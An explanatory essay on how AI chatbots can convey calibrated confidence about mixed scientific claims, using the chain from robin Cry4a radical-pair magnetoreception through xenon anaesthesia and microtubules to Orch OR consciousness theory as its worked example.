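# How AI systems should explain scientific claims that are partly established and partly speculative

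## What calibration means when the science is unfinished

Many scientific claims combine a well-tested mechanism with an extension that is untested or poorly tested. When people ask AI chatbots about such claims, a useful answer tells them how strong the evidence is for each part. Part of that task is what researchers who study forecasting and language models call calibration, the match between how sure a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. The idea is simple for questions with known answers but harder to apply when the science is unfinished.

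Suppose a reader has heard that robins use quantum effects to navigate, and asks a chatbot whether this shows that the mind is quantum too. The chatbot might reply, "Yes. Birds already navigate by quantum effects, and the microtubules in your neurons use the same effects to produce consciousness." Or it might reply, "No. Quantum effects cannot survive in warm, wet tissue, and quantum consciousness is pseudoscience."

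The "yes" reply oversells the science by stating established and speculative claims with equal confidence. Migratory birds do orient by the Earth's magnetic field, and Cry4a, a light-sensitive robin protein, does respond to magnetic fields in the test tube through radical pairs (two molecules or parts of one molecule, each with an unpaired electron, whose linked spins can respond to weak magnetic fields). Whether those reactions are the bird's compass is still an open question. The idea that quantum states in microtubules, the protein filaments inside cells, have anything to do with consciousness is far more speculative. The "no" reply is too dismissive because its blanket rule about warm tissue would also rule out the radical-pair compass, which scientists take seriously enough to test, and because it uses the word "pseudoscience" instead of giving a reason.

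### Calibration and discrimination

A speaker is calibrated if, for every *p*, the claims they state with confidence *p* prove true a fraction *p* of the time. For example, a model should be right 45 times in 100 when it reports a confidence of 0.45, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt.

A chatbot is calibrated if about seven in ten of the claims it states at 70% are true. If all of them kept turning out to be true, the chatbot would be underconfident, and its readers would be discounting claims they could have relied on. Calibration has to be judged over many claims, and ten are too few. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated chatbot gets exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time, while one whose "70%" claims are really coin flips still gets seven or more right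 about one time in six. So if a chatbot gives the Cry4a compass 70% and the idea later fails, that one failure is very little evidence about whether 70% was reasonable.

Discrimination is the separate skill of giving true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. A model that assigns 70% to every claim in a collection where 70% are true has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so it can't help a reader decide which claims to believe. A model that assigns 60% to the claim that some birds sense magnetic fields and 5% to the claim that consciousness arises in microtubules has ranked the two sensibly, even though 60% is much too low for the first.

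In practice, calibration and discrimination do not always go together. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted in the same way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration error is measured by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, with larger groups given more weight. Discrimination is usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

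| Question set | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.532 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.794 |

On trivia, the model's confidence was about right on average but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. On the misconception questions, its confidence scores were badly off but ranked the answers fairly well. The second fault is easier to repair. A simple rescaling of the scores cut the TruthfulQA error to 0.154 without changing the AUROC, but rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking.

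In ordinary prose, a chatbot seldom states its confidence as a number, so its wording has to convey it. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may" in "Cry4a may be the robin's compass". *Overstatement* asserts a claim more strongly or broadly than its evidence warrants, as in "Cry4a is the robin's compass" or, worse, "Animals navigate by quantum physics". *Dismissal* treats a claim as refuted or not worth discussing when the evidence only leaves it unsupported or open, as in "There is nothing in the idea that Cry4a is a compass". A hedge can also misinform the reader if it is applied to an established claim, as in "Birds may have a magnetic sense".

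### What a single "maybe" can mean

If a chatbot answers "maybe", the doubt can lie in several places, and the reader has no means of telling which.

| Where the doubt lies | A sentence that would make it clear | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | "I am not sure which protein the experiment used." | Looking it up |
| The science | "Nobody has yet established that Cry4a works as a compass in a living bird." | New experiments |
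| Expert opinion | "Some specialists find the case for Cry4a convincing and others do not." | Evidence or argument that moves one camp |

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds, which Ulmer and colleagues summarise. Data uncertainty is ambiguity, randomness or noise that nothing can resolve. Model uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more training data can usually correct. An open scientific question fits neither category well. A new experiment might settle it, so the uncertainty is not irreducible, but training a model on every existing paper on the subject would still leave it open.

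A model can be confident that a question is open. It might give even odds that Cry4a is the compass and also be 98% sure that nobody has settled the matter. Both numbers can be well founded, but if the model says only "I'm not sure whether Cry4a is the compass", it leaves out the second, which is more useful. Readers may then assume that the answer is known but the model doesn't have it, and look for someone who does.

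"I am 60% certain" describes the speaker's own doubt, while "It is 60% certain" describes uncertainty in the world. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments by Løhre and Teigen in which people found the "it is" form more trustworthy and the "I am" form more agreeable and engaging. A chatbot that uses the "it is" form to express doubt about its own recall can therefore gain unearned trust, because it presents that doubt as a description of the evidence.

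Disagreement among experts needs to be reported separately because an average can hide it. If every specialist in one field gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, while in another field half give it 95% and half give it 5%, the mean is 50% in both. The specialists in the first field agree that the evidence is thin, but those in the second have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a reader would want to know why. It also matters who disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), which Sven Ove Hansson revised in 2025, says journalists should explain real scientific uncertainty and real disputes among scientists. It says just as firmly that they should describe a conflict between legitimate experts and promoters of unsubstantiated claims as exactly that. It seems reasonable to expect the same of a chatbot.

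### Established, frontier, fringe and pseudoscientific claims

These four words look like steps on one ladder from true to false, and people often use them that way. They mostly record something else. An *established* claim is one that the relevant specialists treat as settled and build on, such as the birds' magnetic sense. A *frontier* claim is one that those specialists are still testing and disputing in their own journals, such as the Cry4a compass. (The word is contested. The *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, an outlet for fringe work, describes its own subject as "frontier" science.)

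In *Fringe Theories*, Gradowski (2024) defines *fringe* in a way meant to be neutral about truth. She considers how absent a theory is from its discipline's peer-reviewed journals, whether it foregrounds anomalies or reinterprets data through unconventional concepts, and how many scientific norms it defies. Her leading example of a theory that changed status is continental drift, whose supporters were ridiculed for the first half of the twentieth century and celebrated as pioneers after 1967. The example shows that fringe theories can be true, but not how often they are, because the many that failed are less well recorded in history books. The definition is also not quite as neutral as Gradowski intends. Two of her norms are support by evidence the discipline accepts and consistency with established facts, so a theory that scores as very fringe will often be poorly supported too.

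Gradowski's examples of fringe ideas also include the theory that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function. Orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory, proposes the reverse, that collapse in microtubules gives rise to consciousness. A chatbot that confused the two would label Orch OR fringe without looking at the evidence for either theory.

Physics also has areas where nobody can cleanly separate fringe science from mainstream science. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, call this "marshy ground" and give the foundations of quantum theory as an example. For long periods physicists did not consider that subject respectable, but by one historian's account it later proved of great value to quantum computing and cryptography. Collins also asked gravitational-wave scientists why they had ignored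 a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. They said, among other reasons, that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the paper was typical of cranky attacks on relativity. Such cues save specialists a great deal of time and are probably right far more often than not, but they are indirect evidence, because they concern a claim's source and what it resembles.

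*Pseudoscience* is the hardest of the four words, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether it means anything definite. Karl Popper proposed that a statement is scientific if some conceivable observation could contradict it. Larry Laudan replied in 1983 that no such criterion works. *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (Hansson, 2025) reconstructs his argument as a search for a criterion precise enough to decide every case and constant over time. Laudan looked among features that a philosopher can check, such as whether a theory makes predictions, and found no such criterion. He suggested simply calling bad claims unreliable.

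The debate continued after the essay. In a 2013 response, Pigliucci remarked on how peculiar it was that philosophers were still discussing a problem Laudan had supposedly settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a renaissance of the subject after the volume of replies appeared. In *Demarcation without Dogmas*, Hirvonen and Karisto (2022) identify six traditional assumptions behind the old search and argue that philosophers can drop all of them without abandoning the problem.

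Hansson answers Laudan by distinguishing between defining a term and diagnosing a case. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, yet even a specialist may struggle to say whether a given patient has one. Similarly, philosophers can define pseudoscience, but it takes a chemist to diagnose a claim about chemistry. Deviation from good science comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline, but the distinction is still useful, just as it is between good and bad writing. And because science changes, a claim can be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another. This seems a sufficient reply to Laudan's demand for precision. It also means that a chatbot cannot tell from a theory's form whether it is pseudoscience.

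The label "pseudoscience" may tell a reader more about how people promote a claim than about how probable it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson compares three imaginary biochemists. The first misreads a single experiment as showing that a protein has an essential role in muscle contraction. The second does sloppy experiments in many areas but pushes no particular theory. The third also does sloppy experiments, but always concludes that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists do not accept. Common usage reserves "pseudoscience" for the third because she promotes a deviant doctrine, although her data are no worse than the others'. Other accounts in the entry also consider conduct. Paul Thagard once pointed to communities that make little attempt to solve their theory's problems and are selective about confirmations, and Victor Moberger points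 to a culpable lack of care about whether one's claims are warranted. Popper granted that pseudoscience may happen to stumble upon the truth.

Correctly labeling a doctrine pseudoscience does, however, give some evidence against its claims. In a 2020 reply to a critic, Hansson says a doctrine is pseudoscience only if it contains at least one statement too unreliable to be trusted at all and its major proponents present the doctrine as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. But readers need to know why a claim is unreliable. Researchers have tested astrology and refuted it, so its low probability follows from the tests. Other claims have no trustworthy support, so their probability falls back to whatever it would have been had nobody promoted them.

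Hansson also distinguishes a doctrine, which its adherents assert as true, from a hypothesis, which its proponents offer for testing. The same sentence about microtubules can be a hypothesis in a laboratory and a doctrine in an advertisement for a "quantum healing" course, but it is equally likely to be true in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars agree almost unanimously on the clear cases, such as homeopathy, dowsing and creationism, but disagree almost completely on the general criteria. A chatbot can therefore rely on scholarly agreement when someone asks about homeopathy, but has to examine the evidence when the question is about quantum biology.

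### Claims without an answer key

Researchers have measured the calibration of language models almost entirely on questions whose answers are already known. A typical study, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), covers eleven open models on multiple-choice questions from grade-school science and TruthfulQA. It uses 200 questions from each set to fit corrections to the models' stated confidence, then measures the result on the remaining 1,271 science questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions. Both steps require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for the claim that consciousness arises in microtubules.

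There are reasons to doubt that a model which is well calibrated on trivia will also be well calibrated on questions that have no answer key yet. Calibration transfers poorly even between questions that do have keys, as the small Llama model's jump in error from 0.046 to 0.386 suggests. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 TriviaQA questions to six commercial models and changed only the social setting, casting the model as an employee trying to impress a boss or as a suspect under interrogation. Calibration shifted drastically. It also shifted between academic subjects, and the errors ran as high as 44%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

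A deeper reason is that trivia tests only one of the three kinds of doubt. A trivia question has an answer that the model either has learned or hasn't, so a model can do well by tracking how firmly it recalls the answer. On an open question, that signal could mislead. People have written a great deal about quantum consciousness, so a model may recall the theory easily and in detail, but that is no evidence that the theory is true.

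Waiting to see which claims hold up is of limited help in checking a model's calibration. The claims that science settles within a few years are the ones that were easiest to test, so a model's record on them is weak evidence of how well it judges the rest. People stop working on many failed theories without ever disproving them.

Some claims would be hard to mark as established or speculative even if we knew all the facts, because they are ambiguous. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators deciding which statements were scientifically check-worthy agreed on "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" and disagreed most often about statements with more than one reading. "Quantum effects play a role in the brain", for example, is trivially true if it means that brains consist of molecules, but highly speculative if it means that quantum states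 shape thought.

When there is no answer key, a test can score a model's wording instead of its accuracy. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test that asks a model about contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and automatically counts hedging phrases. The test flags a model as overconfident if significantly more than 33% of its answers contain no hedge, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges on such topics at least 67% of the time. That threshold is a convention and isn't based on any hit rate. The test can catch a model that never hedges, but it would pass one that put "may" into every sentence, including the one about birds having a magnetic sense, so it needs a counterpart on settled topics.

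Some related questions do have known answers. Evaluators can look up whether anyone has reported measuring Cry4a's radical pairs inside a living robin, or the result of an experiment once somebody has run it, and mark a chatbot's answers right or wrong. For the open claim itself, they can only compare the chatbot's confidence with the current evidence, and they first have to judge how strong that evidence is.

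## From bird navigation to quantum consciousness: what the evidence shows for each claim

Eight claims lead from the robin's magnetic sense to the quantum theory of consciousness:

1. Migratory birds orient by the Earth's magnetic field.
2. Radical-pair reactions respond to magnetic fields.
3. The robin protein Cry4a does so in the test tube.
4. Cry4a radical pairs are the birds' compass.
5. Radical pairs explain the effects of weak magnetic fields on other organisms.
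6. The nuclear spin of an anaesthetic alters how well it works.
7. Quantum states in microtubules affect how neurons work.
8. Consciousness arises from quantum collapse in microtubules.

The earlier claims in the list don't establish the later ones. Birds could have a magnetic compass that doesn't depend on radical pairs, and Cry4a could be the magnetic sensor in birds even if microtubules had no role in thought.

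### The birds' compass sense

During the migration season, a caged robin hops in the direction it would otherwise fly. If researchers use electric coils to turn the magnetic field around the cage, the robin changes direction to match. Biologists have known about this sense for sixty years. Unlike a hiker's compass, it does not distinguish north from south. *Weak Broadband Electromagnetic Fields are More Disruptive to Magnetic Compass Orientation* (Schwarze et al., 2016) explains that the birds use the angle between the field lines and the ground, which tells them only which way is towards the pole and which towards the equator.

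Nobody has found the sensor that birds use to detect the Earth's magnetic field. *A hybrid compass mechanism combining radical pairs and magnetite crystals* (Hore, 2026) describes the two main candidates. One is a crystal of magnetite, an iron oxide, that swings into line with the field and pulls open channels in a cell membrane. The other is a radical-pair reaction in the eye. Several groups have tried to record nerve cells responding to the field's direction, but according to Hore, their results either could not be replicated or have not yet been independently replicated. This leaves a gap in the explanation of the sense but does not cast doubt on the behaviour itself. Birds also navigate by the sun and stars.

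### How a weak field can alter a chemical reaction

Chemists worked out in the late 1960s why some reactions respond to magnetic fields, and in 1978 Klaus Schulten and colleagues suggested that birds might use such a reaction. Many people thought the idea implausible because the Earth's field is so weak, about 50 microtesla (millionths of a tesla). Flipping an electron's spin in it takes about 9 × 10⁻²⁸ joules, roughly a five-millionth of the typical energy of thermal motion at body temperature (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules). An influence that small normally has no effect on chemistry.

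Radical pairs are an exception because the field acts on the timing of the reaction. In Cry4a the steps are as follows.

1. Blue light excites the flavin, a light-absorbing molecule held inside the protein.
2. In less than a trillionth of a second, the excited flavin takes an electron from the nearest of four tryptophans, amino acids that form a chain leading to the protein's surface. That tryptophan then takes an electron from the next one along, and so on. Luo, Hungerland and colleagues (2025), in *Protein and Solvent Reorganization Drives Radical Pair Stability in Avian Cryptochrome 4a*, give about 30 trillionths of a second for the second hop and 140 for the third. The flavin ends up with one unpaired electron and a tryptophan about two nanometres away with another. These are the radical pair.
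3. The two spins start out opposed, in what physicists call a singlet state. The atomic nuclei near each electron are tiny magnets, and they differ at the two ends, so the two spins turn at different rates. The pair therefore oscillates between the singlet and a triplet state, in which the spins are aligned in a different way.
4. An outside magnetic field changes this oscillation, and with it the share of time that the pair spends as a singlet.
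5. Only a singlet pair can pass the electron back and return the protein to its resting state. A pair in either state can go on to a longer-lived form, which might start a signal in the cell. The field thus alters how much of the long-lived form the reaction yields.

A photon of blue light supplies the energy for the reaction, about a hundred times the thermal energy. The magnetic field can therefore be too weak to drive the reaction and still influence which of two available reaction paths the radical pair takes.

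Heat scrambles the spins slowly, because jostling molecules affect them only weakly. In the Earth's field an electron's spin turns once in about 700 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so the pair has to last about that long with its spins still correlated. In *What Computational Simulations Tell Us about Cryptochromes in Magnetoreception*, Cascone, Cupellini and Mennucci (2026) add that the two routes must run at similar rates and that the electrons must be far enough apart not to lock each other's spins.

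The mechanism could also indicate direction. The nuclei act on the electrons more strongly along some axes of the molecule than along others, so the yield can depend on which way the protein faces in the field. Reversing the field leaves the yield unchanged, which fits a compass that does not distinguish north from south.

The response of radical pairs to magnetic fields of a few millitesla (thousandths of a tesla) is ordinary physical chemistry. The evidence is thinner at the strength of the Earth's field. In *Chemical compass behaviour at microtesla magnetic fields strengthens the radical pair hypothesis*, Kerpal and colleagues (2019) showed that an artificial radical pair responds to the direction of fields this weak. A radical pair can therefore work as a compass in principle, but chemists can choose a molecule for its sensitivity, so it remains open whether any natural protein is sensitive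 enough.

### Robin Cry4a in the test tube

Xu, Jarocha and colleagues (2021) reported the main experiment on the robin's protein in *Magnetic sensitivity of cryptochrome 4 from a migratory songbird*. They made the protein in bacteria, purified it, lit it with blue light and measured how much light the resulting radicals absorbed with a magnetic field on and off. They did the same with Cry4 from chickens and pigeons, which do not migrate. For the comparison, they used a 30-millitesla field, 600 times as strong as the Earth's.

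The field reduced the yield of radicals in the robin protein for more than ten microseconds (millionths of a second). In the same measurement on the chicken and pigeon proteins, the team could see almost no effect above the noise. Cascone and colleagues give the field in this comparison as 10 millitesla, which is a small error. A chatbot will repeat such errors if it takes its figures from reviews.

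The team also made four altered versions of the robin protein, each with one tryptophan replaced by phenylalanine, an amino acid that cannot pass the electron along. Without the first tryptophan, they detected no radicals. Without the second or third, the radicals disappeared within about a nanosecond, much too soon for a weak field to affect them. Without the fourth, the pair still formed and responded to the field more strongly than in the natural protein. The radicals changed when the team altered the chain, which is good evidence that the magnetic response comes from the radical pair and not from a fault in the apparatus.

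The comparison between species has held up less well. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if Cry4 is a compass, evolution should have made it more sensitive in a bird that migrates at night. Gravell, Murton and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Xu's, then studied the chicken protein in *Spectroscopic Characterization of Radical Pair Photochemistry in Nonmigratory Avian Cryptochromes* (2025) and found that it also responds to a 30-millitesla field. An earlier survey of 363 bird genomes had suggested that natural selection favoured the robin's versions of two amino acids in migratory songbirds. Gravell and colleagues put each version into the chicken protein separately, and neither changed the magnetic response. They concluded that any difference between robin and chicken must lie in how the protein passes the signal on.

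There is now stronger evidence that bird Cry4a responds to magnetic fields, but the argument that the robin's version is specially tuned has become weaker. Pigeons were always an imperfect comparison because, although they don't migrate, behavioural experiments show that they use the Earth's magnetic field.

### Is Cry4a the compass?

Unlike the previous claim, this one rests on inference. Researchers have measured how a purified protein responds to a strong magnetic field, and from this they infer how it behaves in a living eye, where the field is hundreds of times weaker.

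Several facts make Cry4a the best candidate. It sits in the double cones, light-sensitive cells of the retina whose stacked membranes could hold it in a fixed direction. Its levels peak in the migration season. It binds the flavin firmly, whereas two related bird proteins, Cry1 and Cry2, seem to have lost the ability to do so. A second form of the protein, Cry4b, is no longer a likely candidate. Xu, Pattani Ameerjan and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptochrome 4b protein is probably irrelevant for radical pair-based magnetoreception*, found that it does not bind the flavin, and they could not detect it in the robin's retina. That title is easy to misread as ruling out Cry4 in general, but the result does not weaken the case for Cry4a.

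Tests with radio noise give some of the best evidence from living birds. The theory predicts that radio waves can disturb a flavin–tryptophan pair only below about 116 megahertz. Hore describes experiments in which Eurasian blackcaps lost their magnetic compass in weak noise at 1–10 and 75–85 megahertz, but kept it in noise of similar strength around 140 and 240 megahertz. These results match a prediction that could easily have been wrong. The theory does much worse at predicting how strong the noise must be. According to its calculations, the noise that disoriented the birds was at least a thousand times too weak to change the yield noticeably.

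The main objection to the Cry4a compass is a similar shortfall in sensitivity. Nobody has yet measured a directional effect at 50 microtesla in any cryptochrome, the family of proteins to which Cry4a belongs. Simulations offer little comfort, because the predicted effect shrinks as they become more realistic. Hore calculated how much the yield varies with the direction of the Earth's field when the model includes more of the magnetic nuclei in the flavin and tryptophan:

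| Nuclei in the model | Variation in yield with direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 0.00023 |
| 14 | 0.000085 |

If the last of these figures is correct, a songbird's eye on a clear, moonless night would receive about a hundredth of the light the bird needs to find a direction to within five degrees.

The pair's lifetime is also a problem. Xu and colleagues estimated that a compass would need a pair that lasts at least a microsecond, but in their purified protein a large share of the radicals disappeared in about 100 nanoseconds. They did not expect this protein to respond to the Earth's field in a test tube, because it floats freely, without the partner molecules that would hold it still in a living cell and might slow the reaction. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the failure to see an effect at 50 microtesla cannot count against the hypothesis until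 someone identifies the partners and includes them in the experiment.

Hore's proposed solution is a hybrid mechanism in which a magnetite crystal near the protein amplifies the field. In his model, a crystal with a radius of 50 nanometres could increase the signal about 350-fold. But he acknowledges that nobody has confirmed such crystals in a bird's retina, and that the stronger local field would raise the frequency at which radio noise stops having an effect, contrary to the blackcap results. Hore co-led the 2021 experiment, so the doubts about sensitivity come from within the research programme as well as from its critics.

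On the day the robin experiment was published, Offord (2021) reported in *New Study Fuels Debate About Source of Birds' Magnetic Sense* that some outside researchers found it very useful for understanding cryptochromes but disputed that it supported Cry4 as the receptor. In October 2026, Cascone and colleagues divided the hypothesis into three stages. Researchers are increasingly confident about how the electron moves along the tryptophans, though they still disagree about whether the charge settles on the third or the fourth. How a brief radical pair becomes a lasting signal is still largely unresolved. The field's effect on the spins is physically the least established stage, because neither experiments nor calculations have shown that it is large enough under natural conditions.

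Researchers could settle the matter by altering or removing Cry4a in the eyes of migratory birds and seeing whether the compass fails. Xu and colleagues called for such work in 2021, but that evidence is still missing. Recording from the light-sensitive cells would also help. Hore predicts that a hybrid sensor's directional signal would peak in an applied field of 3 to 4 millitesla, while an ordinary radical-pair sensor's would rise and then level off.

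### Weak-field effects in other organisms

Researchers have reported magnetic effects in many organisms besides birds. *Magnetic field effects in biology from the perspective of the radical pair* (Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon, 2022) cites hundreds of studies, on subjects including the body clocks of flies, stem cells, plant growth and pain. It proposes that radical pairs could explain many of the findings.

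This is two claims, that the effects are real and that radical pairs cause them. Some findings do seem to fit the radical-pair explanation. In one study, a magnetic field slowed the body clock of fruit flies under blue light, most at 300 microtesla and less at slightly weaker or stronger fields. A simple heating effect would not peak and then fall. Other findings fit the explanation less obviously. The reported fields range from the strength of the Earth's to 250 millitesla, several thousand times as strong, but the response of a flavin–tryptophan pair is already half complete at about 4 millitesla. Positive reports also cannot show how many experimenters looked for an effect and found none.

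The most important negative result comes from fruit flies. In 2023, Marco Bassetto and colleagues, including Hore, reported in *Nature* that they had repeated two well-known kinds of experiment, using 97,658 flies in a maze and another 10,960 in a climbing test, and found no evidence that magnetic fields affected the flies' behaviour. Fly experiments had been among the main evidence that cryptochromes sense magnetic fields in living animals, so this result also slightly weakens the case for birds. It does not affect the measurements on purified proteins.

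Even the positive results in flies don't fit the standard mechanism well. Cascone and colleagues describe experiments in which the tail end of the fly's cryptochrome supported magnetic responses by itself, although it lacks both the usual flavin pocket and the chain of tryptophans. The researchers who ran the experiments suggest that the tail binds flavin in another way. If they are right, the magnetic sense in flies may rely on a different radical pair, and findings in flies may not apply to robins.

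The evidence in human cells is even less settled. One group reported that magnetic fields change the natural glow of cells under blue light, a second group could not reproduce it, and the first replied that the lighting conditions matter. To test claims like this, several laboratories need to agree on a protocol before anyone runs the experiment. For now, radical pairs are a plausible explanation for a mixed set of findings, some of which will probably turn out not to be real effects.

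### Xenon, nuclear spin and anaesthesia

Xenon is a chemically inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes have nearly identical chemistry, but some have a nuclear spin and others do not. In 2018 Li and colleagues published a study in *Anesthesiology* in which they divided 80 mice among four isotopes and measured how much gas it took before half the mice failed to right themselves within ten seconds of being turned on their backs. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, give the results for xenon alone:

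| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Dose needed (% of an atmosphere) |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5 |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5 |

The isotopes with spin were therefore about 30% less potent. Mass is unlikely to explain the difference, because the dose drops sharply from xenon-131 to xenon-132, which is one unit heavier, but barely changes from xenon-132 to xenon-134, which is two units heavier.

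The weakness is how the team obtained the figures. Xenon is such a mild anaesthetic that they gave it with a little isoflurane, a much stronger one, and then calculated the dose for xenon alone, which is why a dose can exceed 100%. The doses in the mixture were only 15, 16, 22 and 23%, so the calculation multiplies any error in them by more than four. One study of 80 mice is limited evidence, and an independent repeat, ideally with xenon alone in a pressurised chamber, would be more useful than any further theory.

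The theory came first, however. Smith and colleagues proposed that xenon acts in a receptor on nerve cells, near a radical pair made of a tryptophan and superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. A xenon nucleus with spin would disturb the pair and change the reaction's yield. Their model gives relative potencies of 0.70 and 0.71 for the two isotopes with spin, compared with measured values of 0.67 and 0.71.

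The fit is less impressive than it looks because the model has three adjustable quantities and only two ratios to match. A separate calculation of one of the three, the strength of xenon's magnetic link to the electron, supports the model by giving a range that includes the fitted value. However, superoxide moving freely in water should lose its spin state in less than a nanosecond, and the model works only if that state lasts about ten times as long. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that binding to the receptor might slow the loss. They also propose testing the model's prediction that the difference between isotopes should change in magnetic fields stronger than about 2.5 millitesla.

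If the mouse result and the model are both right, some reaction involved in anaesthesia is sensitive to spin. That would not show that consciousness itself is a quantum process. Anaesthetics abolish consciousness, but so does a lack of oxygen, and we cannot infer from either what consciousness consists of. Smith and colleagues also suggest that xenon might interrupt large-scale entanglement (quantum correlation between many particles) in the brain, but they describe that context as "admittedly highly speculative", a qualification that secondary accounts can easily omit.

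### Quantum states in microtubules

Microtubules, which cells build from the protein tubulin, give neurons their shape and carry materials along them, so anything that changed their assembly could in principle change how neurons work. Claims about quantum effects in microtubules can refer to two very different kinds of effect, and it matters which one a source describes.

One claim again involves radical pairs. In *Radical pairs may play a role in microtubule reorganization*, Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon (2022) model an experiment in which about 95% of the tubulin in a sample assembled in the Earth's magnetic field, but only about 64% did when the experimenters shielded it, a ratio of 1.48. They assume that the assembly rate depends on the yield of a reaction between tryptophan and superoxide, and their model gives a ratio of just over 1.3. The original report of the experiment gave no margin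 of error, so it is hard to say whether this is a good match.

The model also assumes that the pair keeps its spin state for about ten microseconds. Superoxide in water should keep its spin state for a nanosecond at most, so the assumed time is some ten thousand times too long. The corresponding factor for the xenon model was only about ten. Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon predict that zinc-67, the only stable isotope of zinc with a nuclear spin, should increase the density of microtubules compared with ordinary zinc. A laboratory could test this without settling any questions about the brain.

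The other kind of effect involves light. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on purified microtubules and found that the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres between amino acids, further than the standard theory predicts. Two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tryptophans in microtubules emit light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. Both results come from purified protein under strong ultraviolet light. The brain is dark, so researchers still have to find a natural source of such light there and show that it changes what a neuron does. Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon themselves note that the evidence that electronic coherence lasts beyond extremely short times is weak and that recent experiments have challenged it.

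Experiments on anaesthesia link microtubules to loss of consciousness in living animals, but not to quantum physics. Anaesthetics bind to tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of, about a thousand times more weakly than to proteins in the cell membrane, but tubulin is at least a thousand times more abundant. In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that they took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane. The sample was small, but the result suggests that microtubules may be one of the places where isoflurane acts, which is equally compatible with a purely classical theory. Khan and colleagues nevertheless discussed it as support for a quantum theory of consciousness, and news coverage gave that interpretation much more attention than the experiment itself.

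### Orch OR and consciousness

Orch OR combines an idea about physics with an idea about the brain. Penrose proposed that a quantum superposition, in which matter is in two arrangements at once, collapses by itself because of gravity. This takes roughly *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules. In the theory, tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition, the cell "orchestrates" it, and each collapse is a moment of experience. Penrose and Hameroff estimated that a collapse every 25 milliseconds, in step with one of the brain's rhythms, would require about 20 billion tubulins.

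Those numbers show how far the theory is from the robin's compass, although people use the word "coherence" for both.

| | Radical pair in Cry4a | Superposition in Orch OR |
|---|---|---|
| What is in a quantum state | The spins of two electrons | The arrangement of matter in tubulin |
| How much of it | One protein at a time | About 20 billion proteins together |
| How long it must last | About a microsecond | About 25 milliseconds |
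| Contact with surrounding heat | Weak | Strong, unless something shields it |

Electron spin states can last in warm tissue because molecular motion hardly affects them, but it strongly affects the positions of atoms and charges. Showing that Cry4a is the birds' compass would therefore refute the blanket claim that quantum effects can't last in warm, wet tissue, but it would give almost no support to Orch OR.

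The best-known specific objection comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In 2000 he calculated that the surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, more than a hundred billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled charges in two places 24 nanometres apart, whereas the two arrangements in Orch OR differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus. They recalculated the time as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

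The defenders had a fair point about the distance, and a chatbot that presents Tegmark's figure should also mention their reply. But their own figure is still at least 250 times too short. They suggested that ordered water, a surrounding layer of charged particles and energy from the cell's metabolism might protect the superposition for long enough. Nobody has measured such protection in a microtubule, let alone a shared superposition across billions of tubulins.

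The physics behind Orch OR is also unconfirmed. The simplest version of gravitational collapse predicts that matter gives off faint radiation. Physicists looked for this radiation deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported in 2020 that there was too little for that version to be true. Other versions, including Penrose's own, don't predict the radiation, so the experiment didn't refute Orch OR.

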